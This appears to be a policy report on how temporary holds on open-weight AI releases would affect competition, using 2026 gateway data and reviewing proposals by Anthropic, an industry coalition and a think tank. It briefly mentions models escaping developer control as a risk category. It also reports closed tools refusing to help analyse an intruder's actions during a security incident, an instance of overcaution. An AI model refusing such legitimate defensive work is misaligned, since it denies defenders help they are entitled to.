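The best clues to the missing share come from gateways, which let software developers reach many companies' models through one connection. Vercel runs one called AI Gateway, and OpenRouter runs a larger one.

In 2025, open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models of the same measured ability but processed under 30% of OpenRouter's tokens, according to *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025). Their use grew quickly in 2026.

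| Gateway and date | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| AI Gateway, June 2026 | 29% | under 4% |
| AI Gateway, July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% |
| AI Gateway, August 2026 | 56% | 14% |
| OpenRouter, late September 2026 | about 60% | 26% |

Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) gives the June and July figures, and TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* gives those for August. OpenRouter's head of insights gave its figures in OnlyCFO's *The Current State of AI Tokenomics*. Vercel and OpenRouter both have a commercial interest in customers who like to switch models.

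In the August figures, closed models cost nearly eight times as much per token as open ones on average. A leading firm's loss of $8 of business to open models might therefore add only $1 to open models' sales. If the gateway's customers had paid the average closed price for all their open-weight tokens, they would have spent more on those tokens than they did on closed models. But much of that use would not have happened at the higher price, so open models' 14% share of spending is consistent with closed developers having lost very little business or a great deal.

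In July total spending on AI Gateway grew 37% while the four largest laboratories' share fell from at least 93% to 89%, so their sales still grew by about 30%. Most of what a leader loses to open models is growth it would otherwise have had, which company accounts don't show.

Some evidence suggests that few customers switch between open and closed models. In *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, a student paper from New York University, Lisk (2026) estimated how customers moved between products from August 2025 to February 2026. When the price of one product rose 10%, use of a typical rival of the same kind, open or closed, rose about 1.3%, while use of a typical rival of the other kind rose less than 0.1%. But the data end before the release of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which Vercel calls the first open-weight models to take a meaningful share of work from closed laboratories.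 A small price change also gives customers much less reason to switch than the release of an equally capable model.

Large companies seem slower to switch to open-weight models. About one in eight enterprise customers on AI Gateway ran one in June, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). The market-data company YipitData found that the prices enterprises paid through cloud providers had barely changed so far that year, and that these customers were moving towards the most capable models. By September, data from the corporate-spending company Ramp showed American businesses' price per token falling fast (Fortune, 2026). The sources cover different buyers. Journal du Net's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* notes that many companies buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or a cloud provider and never appear in OpenRouter's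 figures.

An official could estimate the share of spending that would move separately for each customer group. Suppose 40% of a leader's revenue comes from customers like those on the gateways, who would move 35% of their spending, and 60% comes from large accounts, which would move 5%. The leader would lose 17% of its revenue, close to the 20% in the example. If the gateway customers moved only 20%, it would lose 11%.

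### What could make the gain outlast the hold

Suppose the leader still has the extra $200 million a month when the hold ends, and a fraction r of it survives each following month. The gain after the hold then adds up to

$200 million × r / (1 − r).

If half of the leader's monthly gain survives each month after the hold, the leader gets another $200 million. If 90% survives, it gets $1.8 billion, which is more than it gained during the hold. The gains during and after the hold are equal when about 86% survives. The lasting advantage therefore depends on how quickly customers and rivals recover.

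Changing models on AI Gateway takes one line of code. Among teams that used it heavily in both June and July, three in four moved at least a tenth of their use to different models. On OpenRouter, the laboratory whose models processed the most tokens changed five times in eight quarters. These customers would probably try the delayed open model within weeks of its release.

Other customers commit for longer. Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms used a single model in any given month, and that most of the rest gave one model over 90% of their use. According to OnlyCFO, most companies buy AI the way they buy software, choosing a supplier and sometimes committing for a year. If customers sign one-year contracts at a steady rate during a six-month hold, those contracts run for an average of nine months after the hold ends.

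Anthropic's Fable 5 is a poor test of what happens to customers after an interruption, because it had been on sale for only three days before the export controls and few teams had had time to adopt it. When it came back on 1 July, its daily volume returned almost exactly to the earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it were new. The August data are more informative, because nine in ten of Fable 5's teams cut back their use that month, and more of them moved to Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5 than to anything else. A leading firm with several models can therefore lose a customer from one model and still keep the account.

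A temporary discount gives another rough test. *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* followed more than 100,000 customers who had used two OpenAI models during a 19-day promotion. In the six days afterwards, about 32% still used the models, but average daily use was 1.38 times its level during the promotion. A few large accounts stayed and increased their use. If a temporary restriction works the same way, the lasting gain will be in large accounts. Six days of data can't support a stronger conclusion.

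Usage data, meaning records of what people ask and where a model fails, helps developers improve their models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) noted in its 2024 report that open developers generally lack this data. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that it is the only data advantage left, because any competitor can collect the public text used for early training. Nobody has published a measurement of how much six more months of usage data would help.

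Open developers get some usage data now, because several Chinese developers sell access to their own models. But American companies process 44% of the tokens that OpenRouter's customers run on Chinese models, and the developers normally can't see that traffic. The leaders' records are incomplete too, since many business customers insist that the provider keep no data. Leading firms probably gain most in the restricted ability itself. If only closed models may do advanced vulnerability research, only closed developers will see how defenders use models for this work.

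Grogan cites estimates that GPT-4.5 cost around $500 million to train, so $1.2 billion would help a firm pay for its next model. But that is only 4% of the $30 billion that Anthropic raised in a single round in February 2026. A firm that can raise that much doesn't need a hold to fund its next model.

A temporary restriction might do lasting harm to an open developer. If its model sells for 90% less than the leading firms' models, the $200 million a month of business those firms would have lost becomes about $20 million, or $120 million over six months, which the developer would share with every company that hosts the model. For a start-up, $120 million could still determine whether it can build another model. Customers lose the most, since they pay about $1.08 billion more over the six months than they would have with the open model.

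According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, Amodei claimed in his September essay that using AI to build better AI has begun to shorten the time between model generations. If he is right, a laboratory that uses the best models internally moves faster, and other firms may not catch up when the restriction ends.

During a hold on publishing, an open developer could still use its own unpublished model for research, but developers who build on published weights could not. If the model would have made them 20% faster, a six-month hold would set them back 1.2 months, and releasing the model afterward would not by itself make up the loss. So far there is no sign of a runaway lead in the lag between open-weight models and the frontier, since Kimi K3.1 Pro came out closer to the frontier than Kimi K3 had. But the lag is measured only on released models, and the effect would appear first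 in the models that closed laboratories use internally.

Companies and agencies will write purchasing rules during a hold, and they could easily write them around closed services, where a hosted model comes with a named provider, usage logs and an account that can be suspended. Tech Brew reports that the White House's planned review covers only closed models, so if hospitals or banks required models to have gone through that review, they would shut out every open one.

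AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* describes a related problem. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind share testing methods and publicly commit to common capability thresholds, and a company that helps set a threshold influences when a rival's model clears it. This doesn't show that purchasers have excluded open models on such grounds yet. Standards are still the most worrying of the five mechanisms, because customers eventually notice a better or cheaper model, but a purchasing rule stays in force until someone changes it.

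### The case that a hold adds little

Sceptics reply that money and computing power already separate the leaders from everyone else. NTIA's *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, a chapter of the 2024 report, concluded that open weights were unlikely to change the advanced end of the industry much, because few organisations could afford the computing. It predicted more competition among businesses that build products on models.

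The 2026 data are consistent with both halves of that judgement. Open models process most of the tokens on the two gateways, but 64% of August's spending on AI Gateway went to Anthropic. A hold can still do harm despite NTIA's finding. A hospital-software start-up that has to pay closed-model prices for six more months is worse off even if no open developer could ever overtake OpenAI.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of better chips and algorithms. More developers can afford to reach any given level of performance, and every developer gets more performance from its budget. The biggest spenders may therefore keep discovering new abilities first, even as older ones spread. On this view, a leader's position comes mostly from its budget, so delaying followers by a few months matters less.

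Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, are more optimistic about followers. They compare a developer whose budget stays fixed with one whose spending grows about 3.6 times a year. Cheaper chips (1.4 times a year) and better algorithms (2.8 times) help both equally. The effective computing of the fixed-budget developer therefore grows about 3.9 times a year, and the leader's about 14 times. A model's prediction error falls more slowly as computing grows, so the gap between them after t years is proportional to

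3.9^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t).

The gap widens for a little over three years, then narrows to less than half its peak by year ten. An extra $1.2 billion would therefore buy the leader less over time, which weakens the concern that it would have more money for its next model.

The result depends on the exponent, and with an older estimate of 0.057, the gap keeps widening for about ten years. Gundlach and colleagues also checked the theory against benchmark scores. Models within a fixed price range had caught up with the best, but for models of a fixed size the data were inconclusive, and the gap may have grown. They are unsure whether their reasoning holds for reinforcement learning and for training on a model's own output. Developers in 2026 rely heavily on both, so the theory may not describe the current leading firms well.

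Sceptics also argue that cheap foreign models reduce what leading firms gain from a restriction. Chinese models already process about two-thirds of open-weight tokens on OpenRouter. If an equally capable Chinese model is available when an American developer asks to publish, delaying the release does not benefit the leading closed-model developers, and any lasting advantage goes to the Chinese developer.

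That argument fails if Washington also makes foreign models hard to use. A hold on releasing American weights, combined with a ban on Chinese ones in contractors' systems, would leave many companies with only closed services. Officials judging a hold need to consider its combined effect with other restrictions in force at the time.

The sceptics are probably right that leading firms gain little lasting advantage from a single hold that meets all the conditions in the earlier sections. Their case is weaker when a hold coincides with annual contracts and new purchasing rules, and weaker still when holds repeat.

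### Antitrust protection in exchange for open releases

A legislature could keep the temporary restriction and try to take back the leading firms' gain by other means. Leading laboratories want an antitrust safe harbour, legal protection for cooperating with competitors, so that they can jointly resist theft and distillation. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer (October 2026), proposed that laboratories claiming this protection should have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

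Gupta and his colleagues admit that the range of suitable models is narrow. A released model must be good enough to beat the Chinese ones and safe enough to publish, without giving away its maker's secrets. If such a model satisfied half the customers who would have moved to the held model, the leader's protected share in the example would fall from 20% to 10%, and the hold would be worth $600 million.

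Antitrust officials doubt that the laboratories need protection from antitrust law. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division and two former enforcers also thought existing law leaves room for safety work. If sharing information about attacks is already legal, the safe harbour adds little and few laboratories will publish weights to get it. They would publish weights in exchange for broader protection, such as permission to agree on how fast to develop models. But lawyers at Holland & Knight warn that courts could treat such an agreement as competitors restricting output.

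Leading firms could turn the trade to their advantage. They could publish outdated models and present them as capable. They could also time the release of good models to drive an independent open developer out of business, since a company with billions in closed revenue can give away the kind of model a start-up relies on for income. NTIA noted in 2024 that companies sometimes release open models to become the standard that others build on. If the safe harbour let the laboratories discuss release schedules, they could also agree not to compete on them.

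A drafter could limit the protection to technical information about threats, as the government's 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information did, and exclude prices and release dates. The statute could define "capable" as at least as good as the laboratory's best closed model from, say, nine months earlier. If that model failed the risk evaluation, the laboratory would have to publish its best model that passed.

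### Access during a hold

A model withheld from open release can still be useful to some people. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes sharing more capable models under suitable conditions and withholding them when there is a credible threat of misuse. According to SmarterX, Thinking Machines Lab has described releasing models in stages, from a monitored service to full publication of the weights.

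The most valuable version for the developer would be permission to sell monitored access during the hold. The developer would earn revenue, collect usage data and already have customers under contract when the weights were released. If this won back half the business that an open release would have taken from the leader, the leader's gain would again fall to $600 million. Monitored access would be less useful to a hospital that needs to run the model on its own servers. University researchers could work with the weights on a secured machine.

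Whoever chooses the users can give some companies an advantage, though. According to thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, more than 100 American institutions got Mythos 5 back in June while the public was still waiting for other models. A similar list for an open model whose release is delayed would probably favour large, well-connected companies.

The leading firms could also exploit the terms of access. If "access for rivals" included OpenAI and Anthropic, they would get six months to study a start-up's model before the start-up's customers could use it. If officials approved only the largest cloud providers as hosts, the start-up would depend on companies that invest in its competitors. Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, and Amazon holds a large stake in Anthropic. Access should go to researchers, defenders and small developers under published criteria, and any host that meets the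 security standard should qualify.

### The same safety test for closed models

In July Amodei called for mandatory safety testing of sufficiently capable models, whether or not their developers publish the weights. In 2024 NTIA had recommended that the government encourage audits of the most capable closed models, and require them where it had the authority, because those models' abilities indicate what open models will soon be able to do. Testing both open and closed models would give officials earlier warning and stop a closed developer from profiting by claiming that an ability is dangerous only in competitors' models.

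The same test can have very different consequences for open and closed models. Tech Policy Press reported that Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese model without its guardrails how to make poliovirus, and it answered. The report doesn't establish that the answer would have worked. A fair test of an open model therefore measures it without safeguards, while a closed developer can argue that its customers only use the protected version. Both models might have the same underlying ability, but only the closed one would go on sale. AI Central observed that Amodei's proposals were in line with Anthropic's commercial position.

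The rule would take back more of the leader's gain if it also restricted closed models with the tested ability. For example, until the hospitals had installed their fixes, a closed developer could offer that ability only to customers whose identity and purpose it had checked. If $300 million of the leader's $1 billion in monthly revenue came from unchecked customers using the ability, the leader would lose that revenue for as long as its open rival had to wait, which would give it a reason to want the fixes installed quickly.

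Large firms would cope with this rule better than small ones because they already have staff who check customers, and their biggest accounts would pass those checks easily. They could also advertise a passed test as an official endorsement. Officials could reduce that benefit by publishing every result in the same form, including those of open models that passed, and by stating that passing does not indicate a model's quality.

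### Signs that an advantage is forming

The table lists signs that a competition authority could watch for, with the data each would require.

| Sign | Data needed |
|---|---|
| Closed prices fall more slowly for work that needs the held ability than for other work | Prices actually paid, by type of task, after discounts |
| Customers sign longer contracts with closed developers during a hold | Start dates, lengths and exit terms of large contracts |
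| After release, a held model gains customers more slowly than similar models that nobody held | Monthly spending by customer, from gateways, cloud providers and developers |
| Purchasing rules require a hosted or government-reviewed model | Tender documents from agencies, hospitals and banks |
| Open developers cancel releases, close, or stop publishing weights | Confidential release plans and a public list of withdrawn applications |
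| The open-weight lag stays longer after a hold ends | Repeated tests of the held ability |

Each sign could have a cause other than the hold. Prices for closed models might stay steady because a better one came out, and an open developer might stop publishing because it wants to charge for access, as Alibaba may have done. Officials should therefore compare the ability under the hold with abilities that no hold affected. Suppose prices for vulnerability research fall 10% during a hold while prices for translation and customer service fall 30%. The hold might have caused the 20-point difference. If the difference remains six months after release, and no better closed model explains it, the advantage is lasting.

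Public data can't support that comparison. Gateway data covers customers who find it easy to switch, and Vercel values every request at list price, which hides discounts. The closed developers hold most of the data officials need, so the statute should require them to report prices and contract terms confidentially to the competition authority. Reporting should begin at least a year before the first hold, because officials can't work out afterwards what the market would have looked like without one.

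## Applying the tests to three proposals of 2026

Three proposals from 2026 take very different positions on open weights. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for mandatory safety tests. An alliance led by Nvidia and Microsoft asked Washington to avoid premature restrictions. Researchers at a Brussels think tank proposed giving fewer people access to riskier models. All three leave out details that determine whether a rule would protect incumbents.

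The questions from the earlier sections apply to each proposal. What harm does the proposer want to prevent, and how much time would defenders gain? What is the threshold, and who is exempt? Who decides, what must they publish, and when does the restriction end? Which companies would profit?

### Amodei's chip controls, distillation rules and tests

Anthropic published Amodei's statement on 27 July 2026, three days after the industry letter. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than America's and use it for military superiority or repression. He calls it "irrelevant" whether such models have open weights, since the most dangerous one might be trained in secret. His second fear is that people will misuse powerful models for cyber or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems. Open weights matter to this second fear because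 nobody can monitor or withdraw them. He opposes banning American businesses from using open models, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to carry out such attacks.

Two of Amodei's three measures would stop sales of powerful chips to China and crack down on industrial-scale distillation. Both would slow the Chinese companies that publish the best open weights, though neither forbids anyone to publish weights. In the earlier example of a six-month hold, delaying the equally capable foreign model from month 6 to month 9 lengthened the safety window from one month to four. At the illustrative $200 million a month, the delay would also raise the leading firm's protected revenue from $200 million to $800 million. Because the same delay produces both gains, the measures are weak evidence of his motives.

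The third measure is mandatory pre-release testing of "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed". The statement doesn't specify what counts as passing, who decides or when the requirement ends. Amodei writes that defending against a pandemic virus would take years in the best case. His strongest example therefore supports a restriction far longer than six months, though he doesn't ask for one. He also concedes that testing would have to be global, and include China, to be effective.

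Anthropic's other documents fill some of these gaps. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), proposed in June, would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the figure in China's draft rule, and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Covered developers would test for four risks: biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish summaries of the results and a risk report every six months, and an outside evaluator would publish a review of that report. A government agency would reconsider which developers to cover at least once a year, but the duties would have no end date.

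The framework exempts companies that the July statement seems to cover. A start-up with $40 million in revenue and a $300 million research budget would be exempt even if its model were the best in the world at hacking hospitals. Anthropic acknowledges that a threshold based on capability may make sense once dangerous models become cheaper to train. An earlier Anthropic proposal mentioned a revenue cut-off of about $100 million, so the company has moved towards exempting more firms.

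Anthropic also gave members of Congress a draft bill in the autumn. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), under the bill the government could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of causing over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order, and no other agency could suspend the model.

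That would apparently have ruled out the department's June letter to Anthropic. It would also protect an open developer from a similar letter just before a release. But requiring near-term harm suits models that a company can switch off. A judge can halt a hosted model when an attack looks close, but by then an open model's weights might have been online for months.

Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the bill would let developers pay their evaluators directly, provided the pay didn't depend on the findings. Factories in Gujarat also paid their own auditors, with poor results. An Anthropic spokesperson told Bloomberg that the bill represents the June framework, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. On this point the bill looks weaker than the framework, which suggested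 pooled funding and, in high-stakes cases, assigning evaluators at random.

### Does the same test treat open and closed models alike?

Amodei's critics noticed that each measure suits a company with plenty of chips and no open models. Chip controls hold back Chinese developers but not Anthropic. AI Central pointed out that controls on chips and distillation protect investment in training leading models. Anthropic already tests its models, so a compulsory test would add little to its costs. Forkast called the package "a regime of high-barrier compliance that favors established incumbents". In *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) observed that Anthropic had so far refused to release any open-weight model.

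The investor David Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that many industries thrive under safety regulation. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) found Anthropic's worries about hacking credible, but thought that restricting access might favour large AI companies and wouldn't keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated attackers.

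Amodei replies that open and closed models would be given the same test, and that the results should show whether open ones are riskier. He welcomed industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. His later proposals would also constrain the leading firms. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for legislation that includes "speed limits" on using AI to improve AI. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. That would slow the growth of the private research lead that could outlast a hold.

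Anthropic has also delayed starting to train its next leading model from November to January, to improve security and alignment. A company interested only in hindering rivals would be unlikely to do that. However, InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) notes that the waiting period Anthropic plans to test on itself is 14 days, much shorter than the one Amodei wants in law. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that Amodei's proposals were received coldly outside the company.

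The reply works better for start-ups than for open release. Under one option in the June framework, an agency could act if an evaluation found that a developer's models, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophe "even taking active safeguards into account". If OpenAI and Meta had equally dangerous models, OpenAI could pass by offering its model through a service with a good filter, while Meta would fail if it published its weights, because anyone could remove the filter. Meta's release would be riskier, so the difference is defensible, but a rule worded the same for everyone will still mostly hold back open models.

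The penalties also affect open developers more. The agency could ban a developer from deploying further covered models until it corrected the violation. OpenAI could fix its filter within days, but Meta couldn't recall a model that thousands of people had downloaded. The framework doesn't specify when Meta's ban would end. Exempt start-ups would suffer too, because many of them build their products on weights that larger companies publish.

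### The industry letter and the word "premature"

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is the original version of the letter, issued on 24 July by its first 25 signatories. Among them, Nvidia and Dell sell the hardware that runs downloaded models, and Microsoft rents out computing power. Meta, Mistral and Black Forest Labs publish weights. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in start-ups, and Box, Replit and ServiceNow build software that can run on other companies' models. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit, also signed. According to AI Central, Palantir had just announced that it would work with Nvidia to build custom open-weight models for US government agencies.

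By 3 August, Microsoft's copy of the letter had more than 270 signatories, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI. Google and OpenAI sell mostly closed models, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) pointed out. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* had listed both among the companies that would gain most from a crackdown. By mid-July the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all called for regulation of the most advanced models, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Google and OpenAI could support regulation and still sign because the letter opposes only "premature" restrictions and never defines the word.

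The signatories also want the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power and to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools. Smaller developers would benefit, and so would Nvidia and the cloud companies, which would sell much of the computing. Drafters should check a subsidy like this for capture as carefully as they would check a restriction.

On safety, the signatories concede that developers can't control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. The Hugging Face break-in supports this argument. According to The Next Web, an open Chinese model examined more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions after closed American tools had refused. But a single incident can't show that defenders gain more than attackers overall, and GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits show how attackers could gain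 too. Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to help attackers, especially in biology.

The letter also favours protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". If that means harm that has already happened, such as patients dying after an attack on a hospital, every restriction would come too late for the model that caused it. If it means a danger that testers have demonstrated, officials can act before release. Three findings would then be enough to show that a restriction was no longer premature:

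- Independent testers, with an attacker's budget for fine-tuning, get the model past a published pass mark for a named harm.
- No model that people can already download does as well.
- Defenders could finish a named piece of work during the hold, and giving them early access without a hold wouldn't be enough.

Exploit-building shows how briefly a hold on release can be useful. Holding back an American open-weight model that could build exploits could have been justified in the roughly five months between Mythos Preview and Zhipu's comparable model, but it would have achieved little afterwards. No American rule would have bound Zhipu, so a hold would have gained time only if an American developer had been ready to publish first. A legislature that waited for agreement on the evidence before writing any law would probably have missed those five months.

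Restricting too early also has drawbacks. Masnick, writing in Techdirt (2026), predicts that restrictions would leave the wider open ecosystem to build on foreign tools. The Little Tech Association, which represents start-ups, said that a ban would threaten the existence of hundreds of companies, according to ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). These warnings concern broad bans and apply much less to a six-month hold on one model.

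### Tiered release

Bengüsü Özcan, Alex Petropoulos and Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations wrote *Beyond the Binary* in July 2025 and posted it in February 2026. They object that one company can withhold a model as dangerous while another publishes a similar one with little testing. They suggest that release should depend on how safe a developer can show its model to be, with roughly four levels:

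- Most models stay open for anyone to download.
- Credentialed researchers alone may download a model that exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value.
- Researchers and developers may experiment with a model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights.
- Nobody gets a model that its developer can't release safely.

The second level copies the way repositories such as UK Biobank share medical data with approved researchers, but weights are harder to protect this way. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first Llama model, and within about a week someone had posted them online. A single leak would undo the restriction for everyone, so a sandbox is safer for a very dangerous model.

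Özcan and her colleagues want "credible evidence that risks can be effectively mitigated" before a model is opened. They recommend tests against specific threat scenarios, designed with biosecurity and infrastructure experts. They also point to the safety case, a method the UK's AISI uses. In a safety case, the developer states a precise claim, such as "this model doesn't help a novice grow a dangerous virus", and backs it with evidence and reasoning.

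This is more demanding than a capability threshold, because the developer has to show that the model is safe. Since tests can rarely rule out danger, a strict official could keep every strong open model in the lower levels. The proposal also contains no comparison with models that people can already download, although it doesn't call for withdrawing existing ones.

The proposal is vague about institutions. Safety institutes would develop the thresholds and test methods, and developers should have "a staged-release playbook" ready. But the proposal doesn't say who would assign a model to a level or where a developer could appeal. Özcan and her colleagues leave the numbers for later work, and specify no legal authority for enforcing the levels and no duty to publish reasons. They say the levels could evolve as techniques for tracing and protecting weights improve, but set no review date. They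 also accept that some models may stay out of most people's reach, perhaps with international agreement.

The three researchers' think tank would not profit directly from what they propose, but closed developers would gain. A start-up whose model landed in the second level could give it to university laboratories but not to ordinary customers, while a closed competitor could keep selling the same ability through a service. The start-up would also have to pay to vet researchers and run the sandbox. The proposal encourages open developers to promote existing models instead of releasing ever more powerful ones for the sake of openness. If only open developers followed that advice, closed developers would stay ahead.

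### The answers side by side

The first column combines Amodei's July statement with Anthropic's June framework, since the statement alone leaves most of the answers blank.

| Question | Amodei and Anthropic | Industry letter | Tiered release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Authoritarian military power; cyber and biological attacks; misaligned models | Loss of control over released weights | Misuse for cyberattacks and weapons; safeguards lost in fine-tuning |
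| Safety window | No figure; biological defence takes years | None | None |
| Threshold | "Sufficiently capable"; over 10^25 FLOP plus a size test for the developer | "Real and demonstrated harms", undefined | Safety thresholds that institutes would develop |
| Who is spared | Less capable models; smaller developers | Everyone, until a restriction is no longer premature | Most models, including many already released |
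| Who decides | A government agency, perhaps through a court | Nobody named | Unclear |
| What they publish | Test summaries, risk reports and outside reviews | Nothing required | Nothing required |
| End date | None; yearly review of who is covered | None for the policy of restraint | None |
| Who gains commercially | Closed developers with plenty of chips | Chip makers, cloud companies, open developers and their investors | Closed developers |

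Anthropic's answers are the most complete, partly because it has published much more. None of the three proposals includes an end date or a figure for how much time it would gain.

The three proposals could have treated Amazon's Ergo very differently. Suppose tests had found that it broke into simulated hospitals as often as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which people could already download. Under the June framework, an agency could have tried to stop Ergo's release if an evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, because the framework has no clause on comparing a model with those already available. Under the tiered scheme, Amazon might have had to limit downloads to researchers. The letter's signatories would have let Amazon publish it. That is the right answer here, since a delay would have gained no time, but they might well have also allowed the release of a model far more dangerous than Kimi.

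### One amendment to each

These amendments come from this report's own analysis, and none of the proposers has endorsed them. Each is meant to be the smallest change that removes the main way incumbent developers could capture the proposal.

Amodei's testing rule could keep an open rival off the market indefinitely under a standard that leading firms had helped to define. One sentence would limit this:

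> An order against publishing a model's weights ends after six months, or as soon as the public can download a model that does as well on the same test.

A closed developer could still lobby for a low pass mark, but it could win at most six months without a competitor, which was worth $1.2 billion in revenue in the earlier illustration. The sentence would also end the ban on an open developer that can't recall an earlier model. Unlike the Manhattan Institute's trade, it wouldn't try to take back what the leading firms earned in the meantime. It also wouldn't affect the chip and distillation measures, whose effect on competition needs its own assessment. Six months may be too short for biological weapons, so Congress could set a longer limit for that harm alone.

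The letter has the opposite weakness. Companies that profit from open weights could call every restriction premature until a disaster happened. Replacing "real and demonstrated harms" with "dangers that independent tests have demonstrated" would remove that excuse. Meta and Amazon would then have to accept a bad result for their own models. They could still argue for an easy test, so the change helps only if someone else sets the pass mark.

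With tiered release, the main problem is that a model could stay in a restricted level because nobody has the job of moving it. The added sentence would supply a decision-maker and a date:

> A model restricted to a level of access below open download moves to open download after six months, unless a public body that neither sells nor tests models publishes its reasons for keeping the restriction.

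Özcan and her colleagues might well object, because they think a model nobody can release safely should never be released, and this sentence would allow its release if the agency said nothing. For cyberattacks that risk seems acceptable, since a hospital's defences improve and equally capable models usually appear within months. For a model that could help start a pandemic, the legislature could reverse the default and keep the weights closed for a fixed number of years, but it should do so by an open vote.
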